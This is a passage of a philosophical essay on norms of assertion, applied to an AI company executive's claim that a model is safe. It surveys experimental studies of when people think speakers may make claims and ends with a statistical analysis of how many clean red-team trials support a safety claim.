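"Rational" here has to do with getting at the truth. Otherwise an executive could rationally assert that her model is safe because saying so would raise the share price.

Christoph Kelp objects to the third step. In his example, someone offers you a million true beliefs if you will assert that two plus two equals five. If the goal is to have many true beliefs and few false ones, it seems rational to accept, but you would still have no reason to believe what you said. Simion sets this example aside because it assumes that we should judge each assertion by its results. She objects instead that the argument includes no account of what makes a belief rational. If, as Williamson holds, it is rational to believe only what you know, the same four steps lead to the knowledge norm.

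Her objection seems right, so Douven's argument gives no reason to prefer his norm to Williamson's. This doesn't help the executive in cases 1 and 2, because her belief isn't rational by either philosopher's standard.

### The teacher who doesn't believe it

Lackey doesn't require speakers to believe what they assert, because of cases like that of Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. Stella believes in creationism on faith and readily admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she doesn't believe it.

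Lackey calls this a selfless assertion. The speaker asserts a claim because they recognise that the evidence for it is very good but, for reasons unrelated to evidence, they do not believe it. Many philosophers share Lackey's view that Stella does nothing wrong. If they are right, the belief norm is false, and so is the knowledge norm if knowledge requires belief.

Several replies deny that Stella makes a selfless assertion. Turri found in experiments that people who read such stories tend to think the teacher does believe what she says. Tebben answers in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm* that Lackey stipulates that Stella doesn't believe it, so those readers were judging a different case. Turri also suggests that Stella speaks for her school, much as a copywriter's line about fresh breath is the toothpaste company's claim, not his own. Ivan Milić thinks she asserts only that,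 according to the best available evidence, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she both believes and knows.

Tebben tests these last two replies by taking Stella out of the classroom. Suppose she regards her creationism as irrational, wishes she could stop believing it, and tells her own children about evolution, so she is no longer speaking for a school. If the children say, "But Mom, you don't even believe that!", she has to explain why evidence is a better guide than faith in such matters. That explanation would be irrelevant if she had only claimed that the evidence favours evolution, so she must be defending evolution itself.

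Simion accepts that Stella makes the assertion and isn't to blame for it, but thinks it still breaks the knowledge norm. She argues that Stella's duties as a teacher outweigh the norm, just as helping an injured stranger outweighs a promise to meet a friend for lunch. To follow the norm, Stella would have to tell the class that she doesn't know how humans came into being, which would be a terrible biology lesson. Simion adds that nobody would criticise Stella for telling her mother that she doesn't know. This shows that the answer would be acceptable at home, but not that Stella would do anything wrong by telling her mother about evolution.

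Tebben's own defence of the knowledge norm is more radical, because he denies that knowledge requires belief. Some philosophers think scientists might one day discover that beliefs don't exist. If they did, people would know this without believing it. Tebben concludes that knowing something requires being committed to its truth, and that Stella takes on this commitment when she speaks. On this view, the executive in case 5 could come to know that her model is safe by announcing it, which is an odd consequence.

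Case 5 resembles Stella's case if the executive's pessimism comes only from her temperament and she speaks because of the test results. But Stella's pupils lose nothing by not hearing about her faith, which isn't evidence about human origins. The public, however, would very much like to know that the head of the company isn't convinced by its tests, because for all they can tell she has inside information. If she doubts the tests because an engineer warned her about them, the warning is part of her evidence, and it may no longer be reasonable for her to believe that the model is safe.

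### A report in the files

Stella asserts what the evidence supports without believing it. An executive could instead be like Ingrid, who had good evidence that a neighbourhood was dangerous but believed it because of a black cat. The firm's files might contain a sound and thorough report showing that the model is safe, but the executive believes this because she has staked her career on it and can't bear to think otherwise.

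Philosophers would say that Ingrid had propositional justification, because she had good enough reasons, but not doxastic justification, because her belief didn't rest on them. Which versions of the norm the executive breaks depends on what she has done with the report:

| The executive | Grice, Douven | Lackey, Gerken | Kvanvig |
|---|---|---|---|
| has never heard of the report | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
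| has read it, but believes and speaks out of hope | Keeps it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| believes out of hope, but speaks because of the report | Keeps it | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| believes and speaks because of the report | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

If she has never heard of the report, the company's evidence doesn't make her belief reasonable, even though she speaks for the company. Similarly, a surgeon who removes the correct kidney without opening the patient's records has only guessed right, even if the hospital has those records. She needn't have read every page of the report herself. If the head of testing has told her the findings, and she has good reason to trust him, she has evidence of her own.

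An executive who has read the report but speaks out of hope is harder to detect, because she can recite the findings accurately when a reporter asks how she knows. She has adequate evidence, so she obeys Grice's maxim and Douven's rule as they are worded. But the report did not influence what she said. She therefore breaks Lackey's rule, which requires her to speak at least partly because the claim is reasonable, and Gerken's, which requires her assertion to rest on the support she has for it.

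Kvanvig's norm also condemns her if a justified belief has to be based on its justification. His standard suggests that it does, since a belief held out of hope isn't knowledge just because it is true and good evidence is available. But Kvanvig also writes that what matters is the speaker's justification for the content of her assertion, which might only require her to have a justification, even if her belief isn't based on it.

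An executive who speaks because of the report has kept her hopes out of her public statements, since she would have said nothing if the report had been bad. Her belief is flawed, but her assertion depends on the tests as the public would want. Lackey's verdict on her therefore seems better than Kvanvig's.

If the executive would have called the model safe even if the report had described a serious flaw, her statement probably didn't rest on the report. Her earlier actions may help to show whether she would have, such as drafting the announcement before the testers had finished or delaying the launch until she had their results. Lackey's "at least partly" allows for mixed motives, so an executive who also wants to please investors can still meet the norm.

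The executive's reason for speaking matters to anyone who has to rely on her word, even though the public heard a well-supported claim either way. If she spoke out of hope, she will make the same announcement when the next report is bad. Someone who only wants to know whether to use this model can ignore her motives and read the current report, if the company publishes it.

### Moore's sentence and the lottery again

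None of these norms requires knowledge, so their defenders need another explanation of why it sounds absurd to say "Our model is safe, but I don't know that it is". Douven first suggested that such sentences sound odd because we hardly ever hear them, but he later gave this up. We hardly ever hear "John seeks a unicorn" either, and it doesn't sound odd in the same way.

Douven then argued that nobody can rationally believe such a sentence. The argument is simplest for "Our model is safe, but I don't believe it is". Suppose the executive rationally believes the whole sentence.

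1. She then rationally believes each half of it.
2. People who rationally believe something think it more likely than not. So she gives a probability above 50% to her not believing that the model is safe.
3. People who rationally believe something also think it at least as likely as not that they believe it. So she gives a probability of at least 50% to her believing that the model is safe.
4. These two probabilities add up to more than 100%, which is impossible.

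Douven also has to assume, for "but I don't know that it is", that people who rationally believe something think it at least as likely as not that they know it. Lottery ticket holders seem to be a counterexample, since they often deny knowing that they lost. Douven replies, with an argument like Hawthorne's, that it isn't rational to believe outright that a ticket lost.

If, as the reply holds, a very high probability doesn't make it rational to believe that a lottery ticket lost, it may not make it rational to believe that a model will cause no disaster. An executive whose evidence puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 might then have to state the odds, even under Douven's rule. Other accounts of reasonable belief are more permissive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy even describes Douven as permitting lottery statements and explaining away their oddity, as Lackey does.

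Simion doubts that Douven's proof explains why Moore's sentence sounds absurd, because philosophers had to work to find the proof, while anyone can hear the absurdity at once. This isn't a strong objection, since people also notice bad grammar without being able to state the rule. Her more persuasive point is that some sentences, such as "2 + 2 = 5", can't be properly asserted but don't sound paradoxical. If speakers present themselves only as having good reasons, and not as knowing, Moore's sentence contains no clash. Someone with an irrational fear of flying can consistently say that she has every reason to think flying is safe but doesn't believe it.

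Such sentences raise a further problem for Lackey's norm. Stella has good evidence that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and also that she doesn't believe it, so the norm seems to let her say both at once. Perhaps her pupils could make sense of this if she explained her faith. But if the executive in case 5 said "Our model is safe, but I don't believe it is", news reports would focus on the second half. This is a good reason to require belief as well, at least of people who ask the public to take their word for something.

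### False, but not improper

The reasonable-belief norm permits the executive's assertion in case 3, so its defenders have to explain what is wrong with the assertion if it broke no rule. Kvanvig answers by distinguishing taking back what you said from taking back your having said it. In *Reply to Simion*, Kvanvig (2017) gives the example of Randy, a lifelong student of music, who says that no moderately well-known piece of group music has some players in 15/16 time and others in 17/16. Michael then plays him one by King Crimson. Randy should say "I was wrong, I take it back", but it would be silly for him to apologise for having spoken.

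Kvanvig contrasts him with Billy Bob, a Texas Democrat whom Simion also discusses. Billy Bob reads a tabloid headline and tells his friend Sue that George Bush is a communist. When Sue objects to his source, he admits that he shouldn't have said it. Kvanvig thinks he would have to admit this even if he turned out to be right. The executive is like Billy Bob in cases 1 and 2 and like Randy in case 3.

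Simion objects that nobody can take back a content on its own, because a content commits nobody to anything until someone does something with it, such as asserting or promising it. Kvanvig replies that what Randy takes back is his belief. This makes sense of the distinction, and it implies that an unlucky assertion is defective because of what the speaker believed rather than because she decided to say it. Defenders of the norm can also borrow Marsili's suggestion that truth is the aim of assertion. McKinnon (2012), in *Reasonable Assertions*, compares assertions to bets, because someone can lose a sensible bet without being at fault and still deserve criticism for a foolish bet that wins.

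On Simion's account, Randy and Billy Bob both broke the knowledge norm, but only Billy Bob is to blame. Similarly, a driver who speeds because a well-maintained speedometer has just broken is blameless, but one who speeds because he trusted his three-year-old to read it is not. Separating blame from norm-breaking explains the difference between the two men, but only if we can judge whether each formed his belief responsibly. Simion therefore needs a standard of reasonable belief too, though she uses it to assign blame rather than to decide whether the assertion was proper.

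An apology doesn't show that the speaker broke a norm of assertion. Williamson points out that newspapers apologise for errors, and that authors apologise in advance for mistakes they have done their best to avoid. After a catastrophe, it would be grotesque for the executive to say "I was wrong, I take it back", even in case 3. But a careful driver who hits a child will also apologise, without having broken any rule of the road. People would expect the executive to apologise because of the deaths, whether or not she had broken a norm.

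### Verdicts on the five cases

Every version of the norm forbids the executive's assertion in cases 1 and 2 and permits it in cases 3 and 4, provided that in cases 3 and 4 she speaks because of her evidence. The versions differ on case 5. Douven's rule permits her assertion, and so does Lackey's if she speaks because of the tests. Kvanvig's norm forbids it because she doesn't believe what she says. Grice's maxim of evidence permits it, but his other maxim forbids it if she actually thinks the model is unsafe.

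The norm also permits her assertion in case 6, where her report contained another model's results. E. J. Coffman defends a stricter version that would forbid that assertion, because her belief is true only by accident, but would still permit her false assertion in case 3.

The reasonable-belief norm rules out the assertions in cases 1 and 2 more directly than its rivals do, because it rules them out for the flaw they share. In both cases, the executive has only a few demonstrations and a good opinion of her engineers, which don't make it reasonable to believe that the model is safe. The belief norm on its own rules out neither assertion, the truth norm rules out only one, and the knowledge norm rules out both but also the one in case 3. Under the reasonable-belief norm, the assertion in case 3 is proper because of the careful testing behind it.

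The executive will probably say that she met the norm, since the demonstrations were impressive and her engineers are excellent. She can put these reasons into words, but even Gerken requires that they also support the claim. A company chooses its demonstrations to show what a model can do for customers, and they reveal very little about what it would do for someone who wanted to hurt people.

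## Experiments on which claims people think may be made

The arguments so far have relied mostly on philosophers' own sense of which assertions are acceptable. Philosophers may have unusual intuitions about this, so some have put invented cases to ordinary people. The results conflict over case 3, where the executive has good grounds but is wrong, but much less over cases 1 and 2, where the grounds are poor.

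### The watch collector

In *The test of truth*, Turri (2013) told participants about Maria, who owns too many watches to remember and keeps an inventory. She knows the inventory is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory says she does. Some participants read that the inventory was right, and others read that this was one of the rare cases where it was wrong. Turri then asked whether Maria should tell her guest she has the watch.

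He recruited 66 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and excluded five who failed a comprehension question. Only 3% said Maria should not tell her guest that she has the watch when the inventory was right, but over 80% said so when it was wrong, although she had the same evidence in both cases.

Turri had first asked these people whether the watch was in the collection, which might have made them think mainly about truth. He therefore gave the false version to 92 new people and varied the preliminary question. Of those first asked whether Maria's belief was reasonable, 68% still thought she should not claim to have the watch, compared with 80% of those asked no preliminary question and 86% of those first asked about truth.

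Turri varied the stakes in an experiment with another 105 people. The share who said Maria should not make the false claim was 71% when a neighbour asked out of idle curiosity, 65% when an insurance appraiser asked, and 74% when a federal prosecutor asked. Turri takes this to show that people were applying a rule of assertion rather than worrying about consequences. But with about 35 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 20 percentage points, so he could have missed a moderate effect. A further experiment, in which 100 people rated their agreement on a scale, also found no effect of the stakes.

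Turri then let 116 people choose Maria's answer from seven options, ranging from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one". When the inventory was right, almost everyone chose a flat or emphatic claim that agreed with it. When it was wrong, the most common choice was a claim that the inventory was "probably" right, which is a sensible answer for someone whose inventory is slightly fallible.

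However, a surprising number of people wanted Maria to contradict the inventory. She had no reason to do that, and the knowledge norm would forbid it, since she would be asserting something she didn't believe. These participants seem to have used their own information about the watch to pick the answer that would turn out true, rather than judging what Maria was entitled to say. Many people in the earlier experiments may have done the same.

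### The stopped clock and the hunch

The philosopher Markus Kneer suspected that the word "should" was skewing people's answers. A wedding guest may be permitted to wear jeans even if it isn't true that he should. In *The norm of assertion: Empirical data* (2018), Kneer therefore asked some participants what a speaker "should" say and others what was "appropriate" or "permitted".

In Kneer's first experiment, 337 people read about June, who is at a station when a friend on the phone asks her the time. The platform clock says 5:30. In one version, the clock stopped weeks ago without her knowing, and the time is really 4:18. Kneer asked some of them whether it was appropriate or permitted for June to say it was 5:30, and 85% of those said yes. Only 1% thought the claim was true, and 24% thought she knew it. When he asked what she "should" say, 65% still approved of her saying it was 5:30.

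In another version the clock has stopped but happens to show the right time. Here 93% of participants thought it appropriate or permitted for June to say it was 5:30, though only 34% thought she knew it. This is evidence against the knowledge norm's verdict on case 6, where the executive's report contains another model's test results and her claim is true by accident.

Kneer got similar results from 350 people with a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven an American car for years. Bob doesn't know that she has just bought a Mercedes, and his wife asks him what kind of car Jill drives. 90% of participants thought it appropriate for him to say that it is American, and 65% thought he should.

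These speakers all had good evidence, so Kneer designed a fourth experiment, with 149 people, to test whether belief is enough without it. An elderly woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from. In one version he reads on the monitor that it leaves from gate 24. In the other he can't find the flight, but he has a hunch that it might be gate 24 and comes to believe it. In both versions he tells her flatly that it leaves from gate 24.

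When Carlos had read the gate number on the monitor, 93% approved of what he said. When he had only a hunch, 16% did, although 85% accepted that he believed what he said. Most people therefore weren't objecting to a lie. Kneer also didn't tell them whether the flight left from gate 24, so they hadn't been told that the claim was false, though some may have assumed that the hunch was wrong.

This is the most direct experimental evidence against the view that sincere belief is enough. Oppy could reply that people were criticising Carlos's belief, which only 20% thought was justified. But Kneer asked about what Carlos said, and Carlos could easily have told the woman that the flight wasn't on the monitor. Participants may also have felt that he misled her, because she would assume he had just read the gate number on the monitor. The executive's audience would similarly assume that she had seen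 test results.

### Three countries

*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) repeated two of these experiments with native speakers of English, German and Japanese. After exclusions, 461 people judged the story about Jill's car and 575 judged the one about Carlos. The table gives the share who approved of each claim.

| Claim | United States | Germany | Japan |
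|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's false claim, made on good grounds | 80% | 75% | 83% |
| Carlos's claim, read from the monitor | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Carlos's claim, based on a hunch | 12% | 7% | 2% |

Kneer concludes that people who complain about misinformation object to unjustified claims rather than to false ones as such. He thinks it is too early to call this a universal norm, particularly because nobody in these studies came from a small-scale society. That limitation matters less for an executive who addresses the public in one of these three countries.

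### Advice or permission

Reuter and Brössel (2018), in *No Knowledge Required*, gave the story about Maria's watches to just over 200 people, with an electronic database in place of the inventory. They made two changes for some participants. One was to ask whether Maria was "permitted" to tell her guest that she had the watch. The other was to remove the sentence saying she knew the database was imperfect, in case it made her evidence seem weaker. These are the shares who approved of her false claim:

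| Question | She knows the database is imperfect | Sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Should Maria tell her guest? | 18.5% | 62.5% |
| Was Maria permitted to tell her guest? | 76.9% | 87.8% |

Reuter and Brössel also compared good grounds with truth. In one story, Maria says there is a Rolex in her safe because she saw it there recently, but a burglar has just taken it. In another, she has forgotten that she owns a Rolex and says there isn't one in the safe, which is true only because a burglar has taken it. 91% thought she was permitted to make the first claim, which is false but well founded, and only 26% thought she was permitted to make the second, which is true but unfounded. With a story about who was at a party, the figures were 81% and 17%.

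The true claims in these stories resemble the executive's claim in case 1, but the speakers are in a worse position. Each has forgotten strong evidence that the claim is false, whereas she has weak evidence that hers is true. Even so, participants gave speakers little credit for being right by luck.

Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, investigated what people mean when they say that Maria should not claim to have the watch. People sometimes use "should" to state a rule and sometimes to advise someone on how to get what they want. A friend who knows that a bridge is closed may say you should take the other road, although you would break no rule by driving towards the bridge. Graham (2023) reports in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* that 180 of 202 people said Maria should not make the false claim, much as in Turri's study. Marsili and Wiegmann then asked those 180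 to explain their answer.

Half of these participants could pick as many of three explanations as they liked. 91% said that otherwise Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth, while only 10% said she would violate the norms of conversation and 2% that her guest would suffer. The other half had to say whether she would only fail in her intention or would also break a rule, and 64% chose the first answer and 35% the second. Most people seem to have been advising Maria on how to carry out her intention, though a substantial minority thought she would also break a rule.

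Marsili and Wiegmann next changed the story so that Maria had already answered her guest and it was too late for advice. They asked some people whether she should have given that answer and others whether she should not have. This time, 155 out of 200 people gave answers implying that her false claim was acceptable. Around 90% did so for three other stories about false claims made on good evidence.

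### Turri's replies

Turri had already considered whether "should" might express something other than a rule of assertion. In *The distinctive "should" of assertability* (2017), he asked people to rate an assertion's truth, morality, rationality, etiquette, legality and folly. Their truth ratings best predicted whether they thought the speaker should make the assertion. This is good evidence that people weren't just thinking about manners or the law. But a false answer would also defeat Maria's aim of telling the truth, so truth would be a good predictor on Marsili and Wiegmann's interpretation too.

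Turri (2020), in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, objects that Reuter and Brössel changed more of his story than they acknowledged. In their story Maria has already spoken, the database is "malfunctioning", and the version without the doubtful sentence stresses that she doesn't know this. Turri went back to his original wording and, for some of his 210 participants, removed only the sentence about the inventory being imperfect. Removing it made no difference, but the truth of the claim strongly affected answers, with 92.7% saying Maria should make the claim when it was true and 18.8% when it was false.

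This is a strong reply to the criticism about the imperfect inventory, but it doesn't answer the criticism about "should", because Turri used the same question again.

In a second experiment, he asked 399 people whether Maria's evidence justified her in saying she had the watch. When people chose between "does justify" and "does not justify", 98% thought it did when she had the watch, and only 40% when she didn't. When they chose between "actually does justify" and "only seems to justify", the figures were 83% and 10%. If the norm required only good reasons, the answers should have depended on the inventory and not on whether she had the watch.

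The wording of the second pair of options encourages people to use facts that Maria lacks. With the plainer options, 71% said her evidence justified her in thinking she had the watch even though she didn't have it. Still, these results raise a difficulty for the reasonable-belief norm. If listeners are less willing to call a speaker's reasons good once they learn she was wrong, they may judge the executive in case 3 more harshly than philosophers who defend that norm would.

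The ambiguity of "should" can't explain the whole disagreement. Most of Kneer's participants thought that June and Bob "should" make their false claims, and in the three-country study the question about Bob used only that word. Turri says that a follow-up to Kneer's 2018 study removed a confound (an unintended difference that could have produced the result), and that people then answered as in his own experiments. Evidently people's answers depend a good deal on the details of the story and the questions.

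Graham suggests that people think a speaker should ideally convey knowledge but is allowed to say what she has good reason to believe. Turri once held a similar view and later abandoned it. Graham's two-standard account fits most of the results better than either side's simpler account, though he doesn't regard the evidence as conclusive.

### Testing for excuses

A defender of the truth norm or the knowledge norm can say that people who approve of a well-founded false claim are only excusing the speaker. In his 2013 paper, Turri tested whether people confuse excusing an act with judging it correct. One group read about Doreen, who drives at 60 miles per hour in a 55 zone because a mechanic accidentally made her speedometer inaccurate. Only 49% of those who agreed that she was above the limit said there was any sense in which it was incorrect for her to drive at that speed. Another group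 read about Robert, who tells his guests that there is a rare silver dollar in his library, unaware that a thief has just stolen it. In that group, 46% said there was a sense in which his statement was incorrect.

Turri infers that Robert, like Doreen, broke a rule that people then overlooked. But the two groups could have given similar answers for different reasons. Kneer and Marsili observe about a later experiment that calling a statement "correct" can just mean that it is true. Some people who called Robert's statement incorrect may only have meant that the coin was gone.

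Marsili and Wiegmann tested the excuse explanation more directly. They gave the 155 people who had accepted Maria's false claim the option of saying that she had inadvertently broken the rules of conversation. Only 16 did. The other 139 said she had broken no rule, because she had the best reasons to believe what she said.

A follow-up test left out the phrase "rules of conversation", which a reviewer worried was too philosophical. In this version, 76% of participants said it was permissible for Maria to make the claim. Of these, 74% explained that her responsibility was to answer on the evidence available, and 26% said that her responsibility was to tell the truth but that she was excusable. So about 56% of all participants (0.76 × 0.74) thought she had done the right thing given her evidence, a much smaller majority than in the first test.

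Kneer and Marsili also argue that excuses can't account for all the approval of unlucky assertions, because far more than half of people usually approve of them, while only about half deny that a blameless rule-breaker such as Doreen broke a rule. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Turri asked whether there was "a sense in which" Doreen's speed was incorrect. People can agree to that more easily than they can say that a speaker wasn't permitted to say something. A fairer comparison would ask whether Doreen was permitted to drive at 60.

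### Reputation, animals and children

Researchers can measure whether people trust a speaker after she makes a claim, instead of asking what she may say. Kneer and Marsili report that in a 2023 study by Pozzi and Mazzarella, speakers who sounded confident kept their reputations if what they said was false but justified, and lost some credibility if it was true but unjustified.

In this respect the executive in case 1 would fare worse than the executive in case 3, even though only the first was right. But listeners can penalise poor grounds only if they find out about them. When the model turns out to be safe, nobody has much reason to ask what evidence the company had, so the executive in case 1 may well escape the penalty.

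Turri also finds support for the knowledge norm in research on animals and children. Some animals punish or ignore others that send unreliable signals, and children of three or four prefer to trust people who have been accurate. Kneer and Marsili reply that both findings fit a rule requiring only truth just as well as one requiring knowledge, and that the studies of children also fit even weaker rules. They add that young children have a limited grasp of what other people believe and know. This evidence therefore does little to settle what adults expect of one another.

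### From watches to catastrophes

The evidence about unfounded claims is much less divided than the evidence about false ones. Few people approved of Carlos's hunch or of the lucky claims in Reuter and Brössel's stories, though many were unsure about the lucky ones. Turri's watch experiments didn't test unfounded claims, because Maria always had good evidence. But in an earlier test, which Kneer describes, Turri asked whether Mallory should say that avocados contain vitamin K. Agreement was high when Mallory knew that they did and low when he didn't. The two sides would explain this result differently, but neither has found that people think sincerity is enough.

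The executive in cases 1 and 2 could object that she has more than a hunch. She has seen impressive demonstrations and trusts her engineers, so her evidence is stronger than Carlos's hunch but weaker than his reading of the monitor. The experiments show that people want some evidence, but not how much they want for a claim about an AI model. To find out, researchers would have to vary the strength of her evidence in small steps and see where approval drops.

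They would also have to vary the stakes. The worst outcome in these stories is a missed flight or trouble with a prosecutor, and Turri varied the stakes only for a speaker with good evidence. People might demand much more evidence from someone whose mistake could kill thousands, or the subject might frighten them so much that they reject any assurance. Maria and Carlos have nothing to gain from their answers, while the executive's company profits if people believe her. Participants might discount her statement for that reason, or hold her to a stricter rule.

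Even a perfect experiment about executives would leave some of the philosophical dispute open. Turri compares people's judgments about assertions to a native speaker's judgments about grammar, which are evidence of the rules even if the speaker can't state them. This is a reasonable way to discover which rules people follow. But Reuter and Brössel distinguish what a society's norms are from what they should be. If everyone had grown used to empty assurances from companies, a survey might find that most people accepted them, but that would be no reason to approve of the practice.

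Popular expectations still matter to the executive because they affect what her audience infers. If people expect a speaker to have good reasons for a flat claim, they will take "Our model is safe" as a sign that the company has good evidence. In case 1 the model is safe, but they would be wrong about the evidence.

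## Judging whether an executive's evidence is adequate

People in the experiments expected a speaker to have evidence, but the experiments didn't show how much the executive would need before calling a model safe. The amount depends on what her listeners stand to lose if she is wrong. It also depends on whether evidence from tests that other people ran counts as hers.

### Higher stakes, higher standards

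Douven, Lackey and Kvanvig word their norms as if the same level of support were enough for every assertion. Gerken, McKinnon and the philosopher Sanford Goldberg let the level vary with the conversation. *Epistemic norms of assertion and action* points out that, on their views, a speaker sometimes needs less support than knowledge requires and sometimes more. Someone who tells a friend that a café opens at eight needs very little. An executive who tells the public that a model won't help anyone make nerve gas may need more support than knowledge requires.

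McKinnon, Gerken and Goldberg disagree about what counts as support. McKinnon looks to the reasons the speaker has, while Gerken and Goldberg also count facts the speaker may not know, such as whether the method behind her belief is reliable. If the company's testing software has a fault that nobody could have noticed, McKinnon may find the executive's support adequate where Goldberg does not.

In some examples, people seem to need less than knowledge to assert something. Williamson replies that speakers in relaxed conversations break the knowledge norm and everyone tolerates it. His reply doesn't help with examples in which people seem to need more than knowledge. In one by the philosopher Jessica Brown, a student wonders why a surgeon consults the patient's records before removing a kidney. The student is told that the surgeon knows which kidney it is, but that she shouldn't operate before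 checking, given how bad it would be to remove the wrong one. If a colleague were about to make the cut, it seems equally wrong for her to tell them "It's the left one" without checking.

Defenders of the knowledge norm can answer that the surgeon has a professional duty to check, which is separate from how much evidence an assertion needs. Gerken therefore uses a similar example about a minefield, where nobody has professional duties. Jonathan Ichikawa suggests instead that such examples rest on a confusion between having a reason and having enough reason. What the surgeon knows is a reason to remove the left kidney, but it may not be enough reason to do so without checking the records.

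The surgeon's check also takes only a minute. If the patient were bleeding to death and the records were in another building, she should probably trust her memory. So the harm done by waiting for more evidence matters, as well as the harm a mistake would do. For an AI company, further testing usually means a later launch and lost sales. Sometimes the delay does more harm, for instance if the model would help doctors save lives in the meantime, and then the company has a better case for speaking sooner.

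### Whether knowledge depends on the stakes

Some philosophers think that the surgeon doesn't know which kidney it is until she checks. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that you can know something only if you could properly act on it. The argument then runs:

1. If the surgeon knows that the left kidney is the diseased one, she can properly act on that.
2. She can't properly act on it before she checks the records.
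3. So before she checks, she doesn't know it.

If she were only settling a bet over a cup of coffee, the same memory might be enough for knowledge. Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment, meaning that what a person knows depends partly on the practical stakes. It makes the knowledge norm stricter as the stakes rise, even though the norm's wording stays the same.

The opposing view is that knowledge depends only on factors like truth, evidence and reliability. Williamson, who defends knowledge norms for both assertion and action, doesn't want knowledge to depend on stakes. Encroachment has strange consequences. Suppose an executive and a tester have seen the same proof that a model can't read users' passwords. If banks start to use the model, the executive might stop knowing this while the tester, who hasn't heard about the banks, still knows it. The executive could lose the knowledge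 by reading the business news and regain it when the banks cancelled their contracts.

Philosophers who reject encroachment have to explain the surgeon case differently. Brown does so by denying that knowledge is always enough for action. For speech, they can borrow Turri's idea that an answer to a very high-stakes question is a guarantee, which requires more than an assertion does.

On all of these views, the executive needs more evidence for a claim about nerve gas than for one about spelling mistakes. The views differ on whether, with weaker evidence, she would lack knowledge, lack permission to assert what she knows, or fall short of what a guarantee requires. Someone could accept the same strength of evidence for both claims only if they thought that stakes never affect knowledge and that knowledge is always enough for a flat assurance.

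### How sure a listener has to be

None of these philosophers' norms gives a number, but a listener who is deciding whether to rely on the executive's claim can calculate one. Suppose a hospital will use the model only if it accepts her word that the model is safe. If she is right, the hospital gains *G* by using it. If she is wrong, the hospital loses *L*. If it doesn't use the model, it gains and loses nothing. Let *p* be the probability that her claim is true, given everything the hospital knows. On average, relying on her brings the hospital

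*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This is above zero only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If *L* is 999 and *G* is 1, the hospital should rely on her claim only if the probability that it is true is above 0.999. At 0.99, the claim is almost certainly true, but the hospital would lose 9 units on average by relying on it (0.99 − 9.99).

Other listeners have different thresholds. The gains and losses here are invented:

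| Listener | Gain if the claim is true | Loss if it is false | Rely only if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants recipes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A shop that wants help with customers' emails | 1 | 19 | 0.95 |
| The hospital | 1 | 999 | 0.999 |

The executive speaks to all of them at once. If her evidence makes the claim 98% likely, the cook and the shop can rely on it, but the hospital can't, and it won't learn this if she just says "It's safe." She can wait until her evidence is good enough for the strictest listener likely to rely on her, or she can give the probability and explain where it comes from. The threshold is a rule for listeners, so it doesn't directly follow that a speaker whose evidence falls short of it has broken a norm of assertion. But it does show that she is inviting the hospital to rely on a claim when her evidence isn't strong enough for the hospital's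 needs.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to whoever decides on a release, comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe model with the harm of delaying a safe one. Kaur adds that the strength of evidence required depends on how likely the decision-maker already thinks it is that the model is safe. The hospital needs odds of 999 to 1 that the model is safe. If it starts with even odds, it needs test results that are 999 times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If it already has good reason to think the odds are 9 to 1, results that are 111 times as likely are enough. A company with a long record of accurate claims can therefore convince a reasonable listener with less new evidence than an unknown company can.

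When "safe" means that the chance of a catastrophe is very low, *L* has to be an average, because a false claim of safety doesn't always end in a catastrophe. If the real chance were 1 in 100, a catastrophe that did 100,000 units of harm would add about 1,000 to *L*.

The formula also assumes that the person who bears the loss gets the gain. For a bystander who will never use the model, *G* is zero and the threshold is 1, so only certainty would be enough. Imposing some risk on bystanders may still be acceptable, since people accept some risk from other people's cars. But a bystander isn't choosing whether to rely on the executive, and the probability doesn't settle the moral question of whether it is fair to expose her to the risk.

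### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose the company's testers make 3,000 attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and it refuses every time. Assume for now that the attempts are independent and represent how people will use the model. The calculation used earlier for 1,000 refusals then gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate per attempt, because (1 − 0.001)^3000 is about 5%.

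If people then use the model a million times in similar ways, the results are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 failures. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

Kaur gives the number of clean trials that it takes before a model with a given failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all:

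| Failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |

Kaur examined eight widely used sets of test questions, the largest of which has 2,100 questions. Seven are large enough for the first row but none for the second. Such tests can still show that common failures are absent, so Kaur doesn't dismiss them. If a harm would otherwise occur in 1% of answers, a clean result on 520 questions is stronger evidence than a single failure would be. For very rare harms, the company needs other evidence, such as good reason to think the model never learned the relevant chemistry.

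The 95% in the calculation means that a model with a failure rate above 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a clean run. This is easy to confuse with a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.1%. To find the probability that this model is safe, the hospital also needs to know how likely that was before the tests. Suppose for simplicity that a model either never fails or fails on average once in 1,000 attempts. If half of comparable models never fail, 3,000 refusals make it 95% likely that this one never does. If only one in ten never fails, the same results make it only 69% likely. To raise that probability to 99.9%, the company would need about 6,900 refusals in a row in the first case and about 9,100 in the second.

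### What breaks the inference

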